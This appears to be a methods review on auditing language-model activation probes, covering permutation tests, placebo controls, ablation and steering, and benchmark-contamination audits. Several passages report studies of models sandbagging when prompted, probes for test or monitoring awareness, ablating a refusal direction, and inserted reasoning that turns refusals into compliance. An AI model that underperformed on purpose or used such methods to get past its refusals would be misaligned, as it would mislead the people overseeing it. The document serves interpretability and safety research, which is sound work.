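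The error becomes more serious when researchers run many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and those p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests.

### Shuffling related items together

A shuffle has to preserve any relation between the items. Suppose the 400 transcripts are 80 questions with five near-identical paraphrases each, and all five have the same label. The score then varies by chance about as much as it would with 80 items, with a standard deviation of about 0.056. Shuffling the 400 labels freely gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025, so any balanced accuracy above 0.541 looks significant. If there were no effect, the score would exceed that threshold about 23% of the time, even if the auditor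 had kept all paraphrases of a question in one fold.

*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) solves this by allowing only shuffles that preserve the relations between items. In the example, each question's five transcripts would receive a new label together. If each question instead had one honest and one deceptive answer, the auditor would swap labels only within pairs. Groups can swap labels only if they have the same size and structure, so a question with five paraphrases cannot swap with one that has three.

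Winkler and his coauthors tested the method on brain scans from about 500 people, many of them siblings or twins. With free shuffling, four small brain regions appeared to be associated with height, weight or body mass index, even after correction for searching the whole brain. None remained significant when shuffling was restricted to preserve family structure. In simulations, restricted shuffling slightly reduced power when the items were independent. Free shuffling gave too many false positives only when both the measurements and the variable under test were similar within families. The paraphrases meet both conditions, because they share a label and have similar activations.

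With few groups, the number of possible shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) assigns labels to whole groups of data and tries every possible assignment, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of assignments. That minimum doubles when an auditor compares equal numbers of honest and dishonest fine-tuned models. Swapping the two labels on every model only reverses the refitted probe's weights and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the real labelling always ties with the swapped one. With three models of each kind, there are 20 ways to choose which three to call dishonest, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four of each, it is 2/70, or 0.029. Collecting more transcripts from the same models does not lower either figure.

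### Searching layers and running several audits

Picking the best layer again in every shuffle raises the score an auditor needs for significance. In the earlier example of 40 layers with independent noise, the best layer needs a balanced accuracy of about 0.575 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas a single layer chosen in advance needs 0.541. If all the layers gave nearly the same score, 0.541 would be enough for the best one too.

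Real layers are partly correlated. The auditor does not need to know how strongly, provided each shuffle uses the same labels at every layer, because the shuffled scores then have the same kind of correlation as the real ones. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains that, in general, joint shuffling accounts for dependence between tests without modelling it explicitly. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, ignores this dependence and is too strict when neighbouring layers behave alike.

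Separate audits of different models or benchmarks also need a correction, even if each uses a single number chosen in advance. Braun recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The auditor sorts the p-values of all $m$ audits from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its rank, and reports that audit and all those before it. This limits the expected share of reported findings that are false to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding. Under either method, the smallest of four p-values must be at most 0.0125 to count on its own, which requires at least 79 shuffles.

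### The PIQA audit

Braun's most informative audit of a real model was of the one that Oren and colleagues had contaminated with a random part of PIQA's test file. The withheld questions served as the reference set. Braun took activations at 49 layers for 3,000 questions, 1,000 of which had been in the training data.

The audit had four arms. The same questions had appeared in training either 7 or 50 times, and the probe read either the question alone (about 7 words) or the full record (about 44 words). The statistic is the recentred contrast, which measures whether accuracy rises more with depth than it does in the placebo comparison.

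| Text the probe read | Copies in training | Recentred contrast | Placebo spread ÷ null spread | p, placebo treated as exact | p, placebo error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 7 | 0.0108 | 1.31 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| Full record | 50 | 0.0035 | 1.30 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| Question only | 7 | −0.0046 | 1.30 | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| Question only | 50 | 0.0049 | 1.56 | 0.080 | 0.221 |

Taken alone, the p-value of 0.0075 would suggest that the model's activations carry a trace of the memorised questions. It is still significant after correcting for four tests, because it is below the threshold of 0.0125. It would not be significant if the auditor also counted Braun's four audits of texts from the Pile, because the threshold for the smallest of eight p-values is 0.00625. An auditor therefore has to decide which audits to correct for together before seeing the results.

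A more basic problem with the finding is that the permutation test measures how the contrast varies when the labels are random but treats the placebo contrast as a known number. Braun had estimated that number from one random split of the reference questions. Repeating the split with eight random seeds in each arm gave placebo contrasts with standard deviations of 0.0046 to 0.0057, larger than the standard deviation of the null distribution in every arm.

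In the arm with the apparent finding, the ratio was 1.31. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \sigma_0\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65\,\sigma_0$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the null distribution and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the placebo contrast. For a normal distribution, a one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The larger spread reduces this to 2.43 / 1.65 = 1.47 standard deviations, so p is about 0.07. Braun did the calculation by adding a random normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ to each shuffled statistic. This gave p = 0.0745, and Braun did not give a verdict.

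Braun's simulations did not reveal the problem because they split the reference items on a variable closely tied to the real differences between items. With real text, the analyst has to split on a rough stand-in, such as length, which makes the split more arbitrary. When Braun simulated a worse splitting variable, the standard deviation of the placebo contrast rose about twentyfold.

### Other signs that the finding was spurious

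The uncorrected contrast in the same arm was not significant, so the finding came entirely from subtracting the placebo contrast. Braun notes that a different random split could have changed the statistic by more than its magnitude.

The pattern across the arms also does not fit memorisation. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, but the contrast with the full record was 0.0035 for 50 copies and 0.0108 for seven. Reading only the question reversed the sign of the result for seven copies, although the questions and the model were the same. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears, because the noise that undermines the finding could also have produced the pattern. The gap of 0.0073 between the two exposures is no larger than expected by chance if the arms' errors were independent. A small real effect could also have changed sign in this way.

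### How far to trust the corrected p-value

The figure of 0.0745 is only approximate, because eight splits give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the placebo contrasts are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.31 runs from about 0.9 to 2.7, which corresponds to p-values between about 0.03 and 0.20. The data therefore do not show whether the result would be significant with the placebo's error properly included.

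The correction may also be too small. Braun points out that the placebo and the real comparison use overlapping reference questions, so their errors may not be independent. All eight splits draw on the same pool of questions, so their spread doesn't include the variation between pools.

Braun asks auditors to repeat the placebo split at least eight times and report the ratio. If the ratio is close to zero, the ordinary p-value is adequate, but if it is close to one or higher, that p-value leaves out much of the uncertainty. An auditor could also subtract the average of many placebo splits, which would reduce the error from the choice of split but not the error from having only one pool of questions. Braun suggests nested resampling, which would repeat the placebo estimate inside each resampling of the data, but has not yet carried it out.

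## Trying to refute a positive finding

Even when a p-value allows for error in the control, a significant result may come from a bug in the pipeline, a cue that nobody thought of, or information that the network carries but never uses. An auditor can test for each of these. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a finding that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

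### Two random halves of the reference set

The first test needs no new data. Braun splits the reference set at random, treats one half as the suspect set and runs the whole pipeline on the two halves. Neither half has the property, and the random split makes them exactly exchangeable, so the p-values should be uniform over many splits, with about 5% below 0.05 and about half below 0.5. Braun recommends twenty splits and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of p-values and a uniform one.

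A sound permutation test can fail this check only by chance, because a random split is another shuffle of the labels. Too many small p-values mean that some step of the pipeline adapts to the real labels but not to the shuffled ones. The auditor may have tuned the probe's penalty once, on the real labels, or treated an estimated placebo contrast as exact. The original p-value is then invalid, but the effect may remain after the auditor corrects the fault.

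Twenty splits reveal only serious faults. If the excess consists of p-values below 0.05, six or seven of the twenty must fall there before the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level. Counting the p-values below 0.05 is more sensitive, since four or more would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time.

Even counting the splits with p < 0.05 could miss the fault in Braun's PIQA audit, where the placebo contrast varied 1.31 times as much as the null distribution. If the auditor estimates a new placebo for every split, and the errors in those estimates are unbiased and independent of everything else, a test that ignores them will give p < 0.05 in about 16% of splits. In twenty splits that is about three, but a sound test would also give three or more about 8% of the time. In two hundred splits it is about 32, compared with about 10 for a sound test.

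Passing this check gives the auditor no information about the suspect set. The two halves have the same mix of lengths, topics and dates, so a probe that relies entirely on length would pass.

### Deleting the suspected cue

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can delete it from the texts and score the same probe again. One auditor, who posted the results on a forum in 2026, did this with a probe for whether a model believes that it is being monitored. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored conversations with an AUROC of 1.00. Whether a conversation counted as monitored depended on a single prompt tag that marked the user as a free-tier customer. When the auditor deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

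Deleting any span disturbs the activations, because it shifts the later tokens and leaves the text slightly odd. To measure this effect, the auditor also deleted a random span of the same length, and the AUROC fell only to 0.88. The disturbance alone can't explain the drop to 0.50, so the probe's score depended on the tag.

The deletions don't establish the forum post's conclusion that the probe tracked the text of the prompt and not the model's awareness. If the tag is the only thing that distinguishes the two kinds of conversation, a model without the tag can't tell whether it is monitored, and even a perfect awareness probe would fall to 0.50. A better test keeps the tag and changes its meaning, for instance by telling the model in half the conversations that only paying customers are monitored. A probe that reads the tag will still follow it, while one that reads awareness should follow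 the rule.

Deleting text is a stronger test when the property being probed remains afterward. For example, if every deceptive transcript happens to open with the same greeting, deleting the greeting leaves the lie in place. A deception probe should then keep most of its score, and a fall to chance would refute the claim that it detects lies.

The auditor should delete several random spans and report the range of scores, since a single span may happen to contain something important. The spans should also resemble the cue, so that the control for a tag is another tag and not half a sentence.

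A probe that passes may still rely on another cue, or on traces of the deleted one. If the model wrote its replies with the tag in the prompt, their wording may differ between the two conditions, and deleting the tag doesn't remove that difference. Some cues can't be deleted because they are spread across the prompt. Noël's word-count classifier, for example, separated prompts by their general vocabulary.

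### New data and new seeds

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that distinguishes tests from real use. They computed 480 candidate directions, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer that scored best on a collection of test and deployment prompts. The six selected directions had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that collection, which are somewhat too high because the same prompts were used to choose the layers.

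They then fixed the thresholds and applied the probes to benchmark questions and real user requests from other sources. The probe built from the simplest pairs of prompts had an AUROC of 0.816 and generalised best. It tended to misclassify users' ordinary mathematics questions as tests when they looked like benchmark problems, so it may respond partly to format.

Their other baselines don't rule this out. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters scored 0.598, both far below the probe. But neither measures vocabulary, which almost perfectly separated the test and deployment prompts that Noël examined.

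If a probe's accuracy falls to chance on new data, that refutes the general claim, though a narrower claim about the original kind of text may still hold. Zolfaghari's honesty probes fell nearly to chance on paraphrased questions. Passing the test is more informative when the new data differ more from the original data, because a second benchmark with the same formatting will contain the same cue the probe may have relied on.

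Repeating the test with new seeds shows whether the result depends on an accident of fitting or training. Reassigning items to folds takes little compute. Retraining the network takes a lot, and an auditor of somebody else's model usually can't do it, but small networks show what can be missed with a single training run. In *Refit the Probe*, a single-author preprint, Jiang (2026) trained several kinds of small network four times each. In one task, the network had to track how deeply the brackets in a string were nested, and probes read the depth perfectly at two to four consecutive layers.

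There was therefore a tie for the best layer. In a four-layer Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, layer 2 was chosen for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Removing the probe's direction reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 but not at all at layer 3. To an analyst who averaged the seeds, the difference caused by the choice of layer would look like variation between networks. Jiang avoids this by taking the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the best.

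### Intervening on the probe's direction

Everything so far tests what an analyst can read from the activations. To test whether the model uses it, the analyst changes the activations while the model is running and watches what the model does. Ablation removes the component of the activation along the probe's direction, and steering adds to it:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

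Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is how far steering moves $h$ along $\hat{w}$. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4).

Jiang traces this use of ablation to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They erased a property from a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. If the model relies on the property, erasing it should change the behaviour more than erasing something arbitrary does.

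That comparison is essential because almost any large enough change to the activations will affect the output. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with one moral principle, such as care or fairness, impaired a model's continuations about that principle more than those about the others. The experiment used 48 prompts and no random directions. The paper acknowledges that it therefore can't rule out a generic effect of intervening on any stable direction.

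A random direction can also be too easy a control. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and ablating a direction along which they barely vary removes very little. Jiang therefore added random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of network and task, ablating these never removed more than 0.4% of above-chance accuracy, so the larger losses from ablating the probe direction were specific to that direction.

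The probe's direction may also have too little variance for ablating it to be informative. Analysts often standardise the activations before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by the standard deviation of the matching activation entry to get back to the original scale. This gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. In one pretrained Mamba, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% loss from ablating it was uninformative. Jiang doesn't interpret an ablation unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

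A truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) passed the test. Ablating its direction at layer 20 changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder to find which components contributed to the effect. Removing 16 of the autoencoder's 16,384 latents, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and influenced the output, changed behaviour on 12.1% of statements. Removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe changed only 6.8%, and removing random latents changed 0.7%. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but the model behaved the same way without it on most statements.

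A direction that passes an ablation test may still not encode truth. Ablating a direction that encodes whether an answer complies with the prompt could also change the model's answers, so researchers still need tests that separate truth from compliance.

### Test awareness: strong decoding and little effect

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their direction for test awareness affected behaviour. The probe decoded awareness with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with only 0.517 for random directions matched to its statistics. The model then answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. If the model underperforms because it believes it is being tested, steering it towards "deployment" should restore some of the 43 percentage points it lost.

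| Intervention | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction | Under 5% |
| Steering along the best relevant latent of a sparse autoencoder | 25% |
| Steering along a latent for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% |
| A sentence in the prompt about deployment | 83% |

The probe's direction recovered about two points at most. The emoticon latent, one of five the researchers had chosen as unrelated controls, did nearly as well as the best relevant one. Most of the top-ranked latents were for sandbagging, deception, test awareness and multiple-choice answers, but Nguyen and colleagues concede that steering may only have added "more targeted noise".

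These results suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of test awareness to underperform on these questions. This is plausible because the prompt told the model to underperform, which it could do whether or not it represented the situation as a test. Test awareness could still affect whether a model underperforms when it hasn't been told to, and the results don't change the evidence that the direction can be decoded.

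The push may also have been too weak. Nguyen and colleagues used strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 with normalised directions. In Jayabahu's experiments on another model, a strength of 40 amounted to at most 8.6% of the median activation length. Because the scale differs between models, an auditor should report the push as a share of the activation's length and check that the probe's score changed after the push.

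The behaviour must also have room to change. The monitoring probe in the forum audit steered the model no better than random directions, but the behaviour was almost absent before steering. The forum post rightly treats this result as inconclusive.

### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation with no effect doesn't show that the model can do without the property. In a small example from Jiang, a network stores a value $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry. If the network's later layers use the second entry, its behaviour doesn't change. If they use the first, its behaviour collapses although $y$ is still available. Neither outcome shows whether the network could do the task without $y$.

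The remedy is to fit a new probe to the ablated activations. Across 60 of Jiang's trained networks, 58 of the new probes scored within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, a transformer's probe scored 1.000 both before and after the ablation.

To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, aiming to continue until no linear probe could beat chance. This method, iterative nullspace projection, can remove dozens of directions, so the control has to be a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. On two tasks that involved tracking a running state, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

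The bracket task shows why that control is needed. Removing 100 of the transformer's 128 dimensions eliminated 93% of its above-chance accuracy, but removing a random 100-dimensional subspace eliminated 59%. The difference was much clearer when 32 dimensions were removed, with a loss of 83% compared with 4% for a random subspace.

The negative result for one of the small Mamba networks is easier to trust, because after the method removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the network still solved the task. That network didn't rely on the property being linearly readable at that layer, although it may have kept a nonlinear copy. In larger pretrained models, the method often reached its limit of 256 directions before the probe fell to chance, so those results understate the effect of complete removal.

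Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found a different weakness in removal methods. They intervened on whether BERT represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, and used separately trained probes to check the result. On a scale where 1 means the intervention fully achieved its aim, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 in the final layer. A method that used the same classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00. It also had by far the most consistent effect on which verb form the model chose, with only slightly more damage to the other property they checked.

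They suggest that removal does badly because it creates an impossible input. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. This may also partly explain the low score, since the checking probes were not trained on such activations. So for a property with two values, such as honest and deceptive, switching the value is probably a more informative test than erasing it.

Even a complete ablation at one layer can fail because later layers can restore the signal. Suppose an auditor removes a signal from the last token at layer 20. The earlier tokens still carry it, and an attention module at layer 25 may copy it back. The auditor can check for this by fitting probes at later layers while the ablation is running. If the signal returns, the next step is to ablate it at every later layer and token position, and to do the same with the random directions.

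### Why steering can fail along a good probe's direction

A probe's direction may decode a property well and still be a poor one to push along. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes probes that put large weights on directions with almost no influence on the network's output, which it calls "dead weight". Part of a push along such a probe is wasted on these directions. The paper measures a direction's influence by replacing the value along it for one input with the value from another and recording how much the output changes.

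*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reduces the problem by restricting the probe to directions that have a large effect on later layers. The restricted probes steered the models substantially better than unrestricted ones, especially in early and middle layers, but their median accuracy was slightly lower (90.4% compared with 93.8%). A steering failure may therefore reflect how the analyst fitted the direction. Before reporting a failure, the auditor should try a restricted probe or the difference between group averages, which steered about as well in many cases.

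An intervention can also fail at the right site. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used a synthetic task and a site that other tests had already shown to influence the behaviour. Pushing harder along a linear direction there steadily increased the effect, but never enough to release the suppressed behaviour.

An average can also hide an effect. Jayabahu steered the model that gave rivals the opposite of a secret bit. Pushing every activation towards "the bit is 1" could help on trials where the bit is 1 and hurt on the others, leaving the average unchanged. So Jayabahu also ran a version that pushed each activation towards its true bit. At small doses, neither version produced any truthful answers to a rival in 1,000 trials, which puts the true rate below about 0.3%. But the model preferred the false answer so strongly that a modest shift away from it might not have changed any answers.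 Measuring the probabilities of the two answers would reveal such a shift.

### Null controls and positive controls for the test itself

All these tests need to be checked themselves. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (preprint, October 2026) examines what passing a test shows about a finding. Its simplest example comes from physics, where researchers who simplify a chaotic system often require the simplified variables to predict their own future. A simplification that sets every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 published systems. It is a null control, a candidate with no content that a good test should reject.

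A common way to compare neural networks has the same flaw. The study fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's and accepted it if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. The first score was the share of variance that the map explained on held-out text. The second was linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the overall geometry of the two sets of activations without using the map. When the researchers rotated the map at random, the first score fell from 0.82 to about −0.96, far worse than predicting the average. CKA stayed at 0.61, so the rotated map still passed. Across four model pairs, the test accepted 12 of 20 null controls, and more data wouldn't have helped.

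An intervention distinguished the real maps from the null controls. The researchers changed an activation in the first model, carried the change through the map into the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. The median correlation was 0.80 for the real maps and close to zero for every kind of null control. In protein models, 12 of 15 null controls passed the similarity test, but the intervention rejected all of them.

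The study's other experiment had the opposite problem. Its first test rejected every null control but still accepted many candidates that a later test didn't support. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They named each latent after the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the name if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The researchers admit that the 16 null controls, which included random directions and scrambled latents, were easy to reject. Even noisy copies of real latents scored at most 1.2, while the originals scored between 137 and 187.

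The researchers then tested whether each of 600 accepted latents affected the model's prediction of the token it was named after. They subtracted the latent's contribution and counted the name as supported if predictions of that token became significantly worse than predictions of other tokens. They ran the same test with control latents that were active about as often and as strongly but had other names. Of the 405 latents they could test, 45% had supported names, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points.

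This is good evidence that the names carry information, but it doesn't explain why 55% had no support. Either those latents don't have the effect that their names imply or the ablation failed to detect it. To find out which, the researchers used positive controls. For each token, they computed the direction along which its score rises fastest. Ablating that direction should damage predictions of the token.

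| Model and layer | Latents supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The detection rate at that layer was 0.07 because the positive controls themselves had failed. In 93% of cases, ablating them damaged predictions of the intended token less than other predictions. The test could still detect effects there, since it supported 42% of the latents. The study therefore relies only on the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the latents.

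If the test detected the latents' effects as reliably as those of the positive controls, about 44% of those latents would have the effect (0.40 / 0.90). The true share could be higher, because the positive controls were built to have strong effects and the test may miss weaker ones. The 90% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same score to decide which controls were valid and which the test had detected.

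A second intervention, switching a latent on where it is normally inactive, supported 65% of the 405 names, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Only 30% had no support from either method. The researchers hadn't planned this intervention as the main test and ran no matched controls for it, so the 65% may include generic effects. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to call a latent irrelevant after one failed ablation.

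The main figures also depend on choices the researchers made after seeing their first results. In an analysis plan fixed on 1 September 2026, they had promised to withdraw the claim if the interval for the difference included zero. The first run gave 46% support, against 7% for the controls. They then changed how they named latents, ablated them and calculated the error. The difference was clear in both runs, so the conclusion is more credible than the exact size of the difference.

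The 45% also excludes 191 latents whose tokens were too rare in the test data. Counting them as unsupported would lower the figure to 31%. 118 of them were named after the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article and never in the test data.

An auditor of a chat model can use refusal as a positive control, because earlier research found a direction that controls it. In the forum audit, ablating that direction lowered the share of requests the model refused from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction changed it by only 0.02. Steering by adding the direction raised refusals far more than any control did, but subtracting it changed the refusal rate by 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 from an unrelated direction. An auditor who had tried only subtraction would have missed the direction's known effect on refusal.

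## Reading a negative result and deciding to give no verdict

A test may find nothing because it could not have detected an effect, as subtracting the refusal direction showed. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out that "no evidence" of contamination can mean either a clean benchmark or a weak audit. Readers cannot distinguish between the two from a p-value alone.

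An auditor needs to allow for three outcomes. A result is a supported finding if it is still significant with the control's own error included and every rival explanation on the auditor's list predicted something different. It is a negative result if the test found no effect, passed its own checks, and would probably have detected the smallest effect that matters. Otherwise, the auditor gives no verdict. The auditor has to set the smallest effect that matters before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the test could have detected.

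### How small an effect the test would find

With 400 transcripts and one layer chosen in advance, a probe needs a balanced accuracy of 0.541 to be significant. If its true accuracy is exactly 0.541, chance will put the measured score below that threshold about half the time. For a power of 0.8, the true accuracy has to be higher by another 0.84 standard deviations:

$$0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.025 = 0.562$$

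A test with 80% power still misses one in five effects the size of its detection floor, so a negative result makes such an effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out. At 95% power, the floor rises to 0.582.

The formula covers only chance variation in the score. Steps such as standardising the activations or subtracting a placebo can also weaken a signal, so measuring the floor with planted effects is safer. The auditor adds a known difference to one group's activations, runs the whole analysis, and increases the difference until the test detects it in 80% of repetitions.

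*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a negative result along with how strong a signal had to be for its method to detect it reliably. The researchers tested whether certain descriptions of partly trained networks carry information about the networks' responses that conventional measurements miss. To measure the method's sensitivity, they planted such information in the descriptions and reran every step. Detection became reliable at 0.710, while the real descriptions reached 0.092 on the same scale. The planted signal had to be almost eight times as strong as the signal measured in the real descriptions, so the result counts against a strong effect but leaves weaker ones open. It also applies only to the kind of linear signal the researchers planted.

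Braun planted effects in synthetic activations. At a strength of 1.5, power was 0.86 in the simulator with independent layers and 0.78 in the one that imitates a residual stream, and at a strength of 3 the test detected every effect. In accuracy, the floor is the one to two points between the embedding and the peak layer. Users of a benchmark would rather know how many copies of a question in the training data the test can detect, and Braun cannot yet convert one into the other. The plan is to train small models on 0 to 32 copies of each question and fit a curve that rises and levels off:

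$$g(m) = \gamma\,(1 - e^{-\beta m})$$

Here $m$ is the number of copies, $\gamma$ is the level at which the signal saturates, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it reaches that level. The floor would be the smallest $m$ that the test detects with 80% power. Such a curve may not transfer to a larger model, since larger models memorise more.

Shihab and colleagues express the floor as the share of a benchmark that a model has seen. Their method averages a score, such as the model's loss, over $m$ questions. If $e$ is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones, the smallest detectable share is roughly

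$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

With $e = 0.5$ and 400 questions, the floor is about 25%. If the auditor also has to estimate the unseen average from 400 reference questions, the effective $m$ falls to 200 and the floor rises to 35%. An audit of this size could easily fail to detect that the model had seen a fifth of a benchmark.

The formula overestimates power for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes that should have given 80% power, and tried them on nine combinations of model and text that had passed their checks. The actual power was between 0.01 and 0.74. Simulating the complete test on separate calibration data worked better, giving a power of 0.785 to 0.92 in eight cases and no recommended sample size in the ninth. Some exposure may also be undetectable even with a larger sample. In one of their experiments, models that had trained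 on the answers and rationales without the questions were indistinguishable from models that had not.

Small counts can also look more conclusive than they are. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether inserted reasoning can reverse a refusal by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model. A passage that excused the request changed none of seven refusals. The bootstrap interval had zero width, because every resample of seven identical outcomes is the same. But the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, puts the upper 95% limit on the rate of changed refusals at 43%. In a later test with a graded series of passages, the strongest one turned six of ten refusals into compliance.

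Detecting an effect in one place but not in another does not establish that the two differ. With 11 pairs of prompts, one of Reblitz-Richardson's interventions exceeded its detection floor and a second did not, so they seemed to differ in kind. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison of the two effects, the difference turned out to be one of degree. An auditor who detects a signal in one model but not in another should likewise test the difference directly.

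### The null results on the Pile

Braun's four audits of Pythia models on texts from the Pile compared 500 training texts with 500 held-out ones. None found a signal, with p-values between 0.94 and 1.00. Pythia had seen each training text about once, so these texts had the property that a contamination audit looks for, though Braun presents the results as a negative control that behaved correctly. An auditor who took the null results to mean that the model had never seen the texts would have been wrong all four times.

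Other methods do no better on the same kind of data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by its least probable tokens. Its AUROC was close to 0.7 on WikiMIA but close to 0.5 on Wikipedia texts from the Pile's own training and validation splits. Seeing a text once in a very large corpus may change a model too little for any of these methods to detect. The null results are therefore some evidence of how sensitive the methods are, but almost no evidence of what the models had read.

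The simulated floor of one to two points may not apply to these audits. They used 500 suspect texts where the simulations used 200, which should lower the floor, but error in the placebo contrast raises it. In the PIQA audits, including that error widened the null distribution by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, which would raise the floor by the same factor. Braun did not measure this error for the Pile. An overlooked source of variance means that a null result rules out less. Braun argues that it can only make the result "more null", which is true of the p-value.

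The p-values are also suspiciously high. In a well-calibrated test with no effect, only 6% of p-values would be 0.94 or higher. Four such values would occur by chance about one time in 77,000 if the audits were independent, and one time in 280 even if the two models always agreed on the same texts. Subtracting the placebo contrast probably contributed, since it moved all four statistics further below zero. If the placebo estimates were too high, subtracting them would have lowered a real signal too.

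In the PIQA audits, the model had seen some questions 50 times and, according to Braun, had demonstrably memorised them, but the probe still found nothing significant. A linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, is at another token position, or lies in directions that standardising the activations suppresses. Braun's summary calls the contaminated models "null at both duplication counts tested", although the audit with seven copies and the full record ended without a verdict. Readers who see only the summary would count an unresolved case as a negative one.

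### When to decline

Each of the following conditions is a reason to give no verdict. Some undermine only a positive result and others only a negative one, so the auditor should check which conclusion each condition affects.

| Condition | Measurable sign | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets differ as text | The upper end of the blind classifier's interval exceeds the margin set in advance | Both |
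| The pipeline finds a signal in random labels | Too many small p-values when it compares random halves of the reference set | A finding |
| The control is too noisy | The finding loses significance once the control's variance is included | A finding; it also raises the floor |
| The placebo does not match the real comparison | The gap in accuracy at the embedding layer is large relative to the effect | Both |
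| The test misses known cases | Positive controls go undetected or score below random ones | A negative result |
| The live explanations agree | All of them predict the observed result | A claim about the cause |

Differences in the text can also hide a signal, so they undermine a negative result too. Shihab and colleagues require the upper limit of the blind classifier's AUROC to be at most 0.55, and nine of their twelve combinations of model and text met this requirement. In an earlier set of six, where the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora, the blind AUROC was 0.95. Their calibration still predicted the test's power on those six quite accurately, so a test can have the predicted power and still measure the wrong difference.

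One more PIQA result is in doubt because its placebo matched the real comparison poorly. In one of the question-only audits, the placebo fell 0.018 short of the real comparison at the embedding layer, while with the full record the two matched to within 0.001. The final statistic in both question-only audits was only about 0.005 in size. The mismatch and the final statistic are not on quite the same scale, but a mismatch that large could have hidden a small effect. Braun reports the audit as null, but "no verdict" would have been safer.

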